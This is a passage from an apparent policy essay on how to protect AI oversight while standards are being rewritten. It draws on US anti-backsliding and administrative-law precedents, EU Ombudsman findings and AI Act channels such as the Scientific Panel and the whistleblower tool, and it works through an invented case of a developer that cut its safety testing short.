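As a compromise, a law could let a government dismiss the head of an overseer at any time, but only after giving the legislature written reasons. An elected government could still replace a captured official quickly, but to punish an honest one, it would have to give its real reason or lie on the record. It is unclear whether even this requirement would survive *Slaughter* for an agency with executive power. The law would also have to cover resignations that the government requests, because the White House never formally dismissed Collin Burns.

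## Rules for the rewriting itself

A director whom nobody can dismiss may still lose a case because the rule behind it changes halfway through. Six other safeguards address this by governing how a standard changes, so they matter only during a revision period.

### The old rule stays until the new one applies

The simplest safeguard is to keep the old standard in force, with the overseer still enforcing it, until its replacement takes effect on a fixed date. The law should also keep earlier breaches punishable after the change, because otherwise a developer that has broken a rule can stall until the rule disappears. Under a general provision of US federal law dating from 1871, penalties already incurred under a statute survive its repeal unless Congress expressly cancels them.

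This is harder in Europe. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an offender benefits if the law later sets a lighter criminal penalty, and the EU's courts have applied the same principle to some administrative penalties. A developer could use this argument to challenge a fine from the AI Office.

A rule that remains in force may still go unenforced. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that an agency may choose which cases to bring, so they rarely order it to bring one. A law could at least require the overseer to publish its reasons if it drops a case it opened before the revision.

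The AI Omnibus left a gap instead, because the duties it postponed for high-risk systems had never applied and there was no older version to fall back on. Some delay was reasonable. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, reported in Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), came out in the autumn, after the original August deadline, and covers only companies' quality management. But some duties don't need a technical standard, such as telling people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, and legislators could have let those start on time.

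The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after the standards were ready, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, and those that help write the standards do not automatically gain time by finishing them late, though they can ask for another postponement.

### No weakening without a stated ground

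In 1987, Congress added an *anti-backsliding* clause to the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, according to Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*. Under the act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits each pollutant it discharges, and must renew it at least every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010) explains how the clause affects a renewal.

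The official who writes the new permit calculates its limits and compares them with the old ones. If a new limit is weaker, she has to check whether the clause forbids it. The clause applies when an official set the old limit by professional judgement and the EPA later issued a more lenient national guideline, or when the old limit came from a state's standards.

The clause has six exceptions, although not all of them apply to every kind of limit. An official may weaken a limit if:

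- the plant has changed substantially;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time;
- the original permit contained a technical or legal mistake;
- events outside the plant's control, such as a natural disaster, make the limit unworkable;
- the permit has changed under certain other sections of the act;
- the plant installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not meet the limit.

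No exception allows a limit that would breach national guidelines or the river's quality standards. In one of the EPA's examples, a factory with a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre discharges 100 and asks for the limit to be raised to 100. A limit of 100 would satisfy the national guideline, but new modelling shows that the river would meet its quality standards only at 75 or less. The official may therefore raise the limit to 75.

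Another example is closer to the problem an AI overseer faces while standards are being revised. A sewage plant has been breaking its limit for bacteria. The state then relaxes the standard on which the limit is based, and the plant's operator asks for a weaker permit to match. Officials cannot grant it, because the river is still too dirty and a revised regulation does not count as new information. They therefore cannot excuse someone for breaking a rule because the rule has been rewritten.

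A similar clause for AI would stop an overseer from cutting a 90-day test to 45 days merely because a minister had issued a new guideline. The overseer would need a valid reason, such as evidence that better tools find the same dangers in half the time. But AI tests are harder to compare than pollution limits, which are numbers. If a new protocol has fewer tests but more skilled testers, experts may disagree about whether it is weaker.

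Drafters can also get around such a clause by deleting vague duties instead of changing numbers. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes a case in which an environmental group objected that officials had removed a sentence when renewing a plant's permit. The appeals court found no backsliding because the sentence was an open-ended duty towards the river, not a limit on what the plant discharged. Many AI rules are equally open-ended. New York's deleted ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of serious harm, for example, might not have counted as a limit either.

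### Reasons that a court can check

American courts can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary" if the agency has not explained it properly. The Supreme Court applied this test to an abandoned safety rule in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts in the 1982 model year, and estimated that this would eventually prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. After President Reagan took office, officials postponed the rule by a year and then cancelled it. They reasoned that it might save few lives because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts.

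The insurance company State Farm sued. All nine justices held that the officials should have considered requiring airbags alone, which would have solved the problem of detached belts. Five also thought the officials had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. Cancelling a rule therefore requires reasons that fit the evidence, just as making one does. The other four justices wrote that a new administration may weigh the evidence in light of its own philosophy, provided it stays within the law. After reconsidering, the department issued a new version of the rule in 1984.

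The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had generally tolerated isolated swear words on television. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it later applied this policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four, ruling that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

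Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, that pressure from Congress had spurred the FCC's change. He did not see this as a reason to reject it. Courts can therefore stop a change that an agency cannot defend, but they may not catch a defensible change that the agency made because someone threatened it. In 2012 the court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox because the broadcaster had not had fair notice of the stricter policy.

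Even this limited review does not cover most AI standards. American courts apply it to final decisions by agencies, and the president is not an agency, so nobody can use it to challenge Trump's June order. The testing center's agreements with developers are voluntary, and an outsider would struggle to persuade a judge that a weaker agreement had injured her. A company's safety framework is a private document, not an agency decision. A European court may refuse to annul a voluntary code because the code creates no legal duties. A legislature could fill part of this gap by requiring overseers to publish their reasons whenever they start to rely on a changed code, agreement or framework.

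The European Ombudsman can examine bad administration even where there is no legal act to annul. One of her inquiries concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and a code of practice, including on energy reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She closed an inquiry on this subject in October 2026. As the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) suggests, her powers are limited. She can criticise and recommend but cannot order the Commission to change a code.

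### A record of contacts and drafts

Outsiders can judge the reasons for a change more easily if officials keep every draft, note who received it and when, and log their contacts with companies and campaigners. The European Commission kept poor records in three cases that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined together. They concerned proposals on migrant smuggling, farm subsidies and companies' duties to check their supply chains (part of the "Omnibus I" package). The Commission had called all three urgent and skipped the impact assessments that its own "Better Regulation" rules normally require.

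The Commission argued that these rules were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) records the Commission's argument that companies would soon have to meet demanding new obligations, so a slow amendment would have prolonged the uncertainty. In the farming case, the Commission was moving quickly in response to mass protests. According to the complainants, it published its evidence for the farming proposal more than nine months after making the proposal, when the new law was seven months old.

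Anjinho found maladministration. The rules did not define urgency, and the Commission had used the word so broadly that its leaders could apply it to almost anything. The Commission had not properly recorded its decisions to skip steps. For Omnibus I, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, although its fast procedure allows 48 hours.

The Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions. But the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases in June, points to gaps in these promises. The new procedure seems to cover requests for exceptions from ordinary departments, whereas the requests in these cases came from the Commission's leadership. The Commission also listed "political context" among the possible grounds for urgency, which would include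 a threat from a foreign president. The Commission still has three months to publish the evidence for a proposal, which may be too late if legislators act quickly.

These findings do not cover the digital omnibus or its AI part, which the Commission proposed six days before Anjinho made her recommendation. The Brussels Times listed three open AI inquiries in its report on her 2025 complaints, and none of them concerned the omnibus. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, makes a similar criticism of the digital package. It says the Commission presented the package as technical, although it contained substantive changes, and did not properly assess their impact. That criticism could be grounds for a complaint to Anjinho, but it is not a finding that the Commission broke its rules again.

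The European Ombudsman has examined the drafting of AI standards, however. The campaigners' complaint about secrecy at JTC 21, the committee for high-risk AI, also covered its unpublished agendas and minutes. They proposed transparency measures like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Ombudsman called these questions significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

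### Separate drafters and balanced seats

An official who both drafts a rule and enforces it can compromise one job to make the other easier. A developer may offer its engineers' help with the new text and expect leniency on an old breach in return. The official may also write the rule narrowly to avoid ever having to bring a difficult case. Giving the jobs to two people with different managers makes such compromises harder.

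The people who complained about Omnibus I and the other proposals noticed a similar problem at the Commission. The commissioner for simplification decides whether a proposal may skip the usual steps, and the rules don't say who should decide instead when the proposal is his own. Naming a substitute would have almost no downside. Completely separating drafters from enforcers would have a larger one, because drafters would no longer work with the people who know which parts of a rule companies evade. Enforcers could still share that knowledge in a published comment on the draft.

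Balance on the drafting committee is harder to achieve than separation. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* reports that the complaint about AI standards alleged both secrecy and a failure by the Commission to ensure a balanced representation of interests. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to standard-setting in general. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) says the changes aim to speed up the process and give smaller companies more representation. Small companies may well oppose a rule that suits only Google, but they also have compliance costs, so giving them more seats does not increase the public's representation. Civil-society groups would probably need money for experts and travel as well as a right to attend.

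### Ways to raise an alarm

The AI Act gives people outside the AI Office several ways to warn or advise it. When enforcement began in August 2026, the technology news site Verdict reported that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts would support the Office and the national authorities, and that tools for complaints and whistleblowers were available.

| Channel | Who uses it | What it can lead to |
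|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Experts independent of AI developers | A formal alert about a model, after which the Office may demand information or evaluate the model |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society, researchers and EU bodies | Advice, and an annual public report |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with or for a developer | A confidential report to the Office |
| Complaint tool | People who suspect a breach | A complaint that the Office can follow up |

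The panel has the strongest of these powers. It can send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the most strictly regulated group. The Office does not have to act on an alert, but ignoring 60 scientists would be awkward if the alert became public. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work from a developer. No alert was publicly known by early December 2026, and the reports about the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic do not attribute the questions to an alert.

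The forum is more useful for the text of a standard than for a particular case, because the Commission has to consult it before asking the standards bodies for a new standard. The forum has barely started work. Uuk reports that it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November. They are Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, for the commercial ones. The members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice.

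The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation at work. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have used the tool. An annual count of reports and resulting cases would help show whether it works, and would not identify anyone.

### A breach three months before the rule changes

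In an invented case, developers must spend 60 days testing each new model for hacking ability before release. On 1 March the overseer finds that a developer stopped after 25 days, a violation that carries a €15 million fine. A new version of the rule is due on 1 June, and the latest draft requires 40 days.

Suppose none of the safeguards exists. The developer's head of policy calls the official in charge of the new rule, who also supervises the inspectors. He says that 40 days is unrealistic and offers two engineers, whom she needs, to help design the new test. The next draft requires 25 days, with no reasons given. When the inspectors ask about the breach, she tells them to wait for the new text. On 1 June a 25-day test becomes legal, and she closes the file. The three-month delay was worth €15 million to the developer. She has not taken a bribe or lied to anyone, and the public never learns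 that there was a case.

Under the safeguards, a different manager supervises the inspectors, and the breach remains punishable after 1 June. In the earlier inequality, the chance that the finding becomes moot falls to zero, so an overseer who would have dropped the case because of the revision now pursues it. The developer can still call the drafting official, but she has to log the call and the offer. If she then proposes 25 days, a civil-society member of the committee can ask why the new minimum exactly matches the length of the developer's test.

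She also has to justify anything shorter than 60 days. Suppose the evidence shows that new tools find in 35 days what used to take 60, but that a 25-day test misses some serious weaknesses. The new rule then requires 35 days. The overseer fines a developer that tested for only 25 days under the old rule and orders ten more days of testing, because the evidence no longer supports requiring the full 60. If the inspectors' manager tries to suppress the case, one of them can report it, though an inspector at a national authority would need protection from her own employer as well.

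The safeguards would protect the developer if the pressure came from the other side. Campaigners might persuade the drafters to require 90 days of testing and then demand a fine based on the 65 days the developer missed under the new rule. The overseer would have to count the 35 days the developer missed under the old one. A developer that had tested for the full 60 days required by the old rule would owe nothing.

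The procedure has limits. The model was already on the market when the inspectors found the breach, and a minister willing to defend a weaker rule in public can still get one. The developer may also decide that releasing its model five weeks early is worth €15 million.

### Speed, emergencies and private lobbying

Fixed rules for AI go out of date quickly. A test that lists last year's tricks for getting past a model's safeguards may miss newer ones, and an overseer that has to enforce it until a replacement is ready wastes its staff's time. One solution is to put the general duty in the main text and the list of tricks in an annex that testers can update within days. Testers could add tests freely but would have to give a reason for removing one, such as that no current model fails it.

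A ban on weakening rules may also discourage people from accepting strict ones. The article *Antibacksliding* compares a discharge permit to a contract and advises permit holders to examine its limits carefully before agreeing to them. AI developers would do the same. If Anthropic had known in 2023 that it could never withdraw its promise to pause development, it might not have made it. The ban should therefore probably apply to binding rules, while companies should only have to give notice and publish their reasons when they change a voluntary promise.

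Procedure can also delay tightening a standard when the need is urgent. If a new model turns out to help people make a pathogen, an overseer cannot spend six months consulting the public on a stricter test. It needs the power to issue an emergency rule that takes effect at once and later expires. American workplace safety law gives the Labor Department such a power. If workers face a grave danger, the department can issue a temporary standard immediately, but it must adopt a permanent one within six months through the usual procedure. The department has rarely used this power, and courts have blocked several of the standards, including the 2021 rule that large employers require vaccination or testing for Covid-19.

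An emergency order for AI might last 30 days, with one extension, and require written reasons from the start. Thirty days would have covered the nearly three weeks that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models. A president could still abuse this power against a company he disliked, but the company would know when the order ended and which reasons it had to answer. The overseer should not be able to renew the order repeatedly, because officials tend to find emergency powers convenient. Anjinho feared that urgent law-making could become the norm in the EU, and two of the three proposals she examined loosened duties for companies or farmers.

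Lobbyists may respond to a public log by avoiding the officials who keep it. A chief executive can call a minister's adviser instead of the drafting team, or raise the subject at a dinner. Officials may also write less down. The log should therefore cover anyone who gives the drafters instructions, including political advisers. Companies should be able to submit trade secrets in a confidential annex with a public summary.

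Some private lobbying would continue, but it is less useful where judicial review applies. An agency has to defend its decision in court using only the reasons it gave at the time. If a company made its best argument only in private, the agency has to put that argument on the record before relying on it, and opponents can then answer it.
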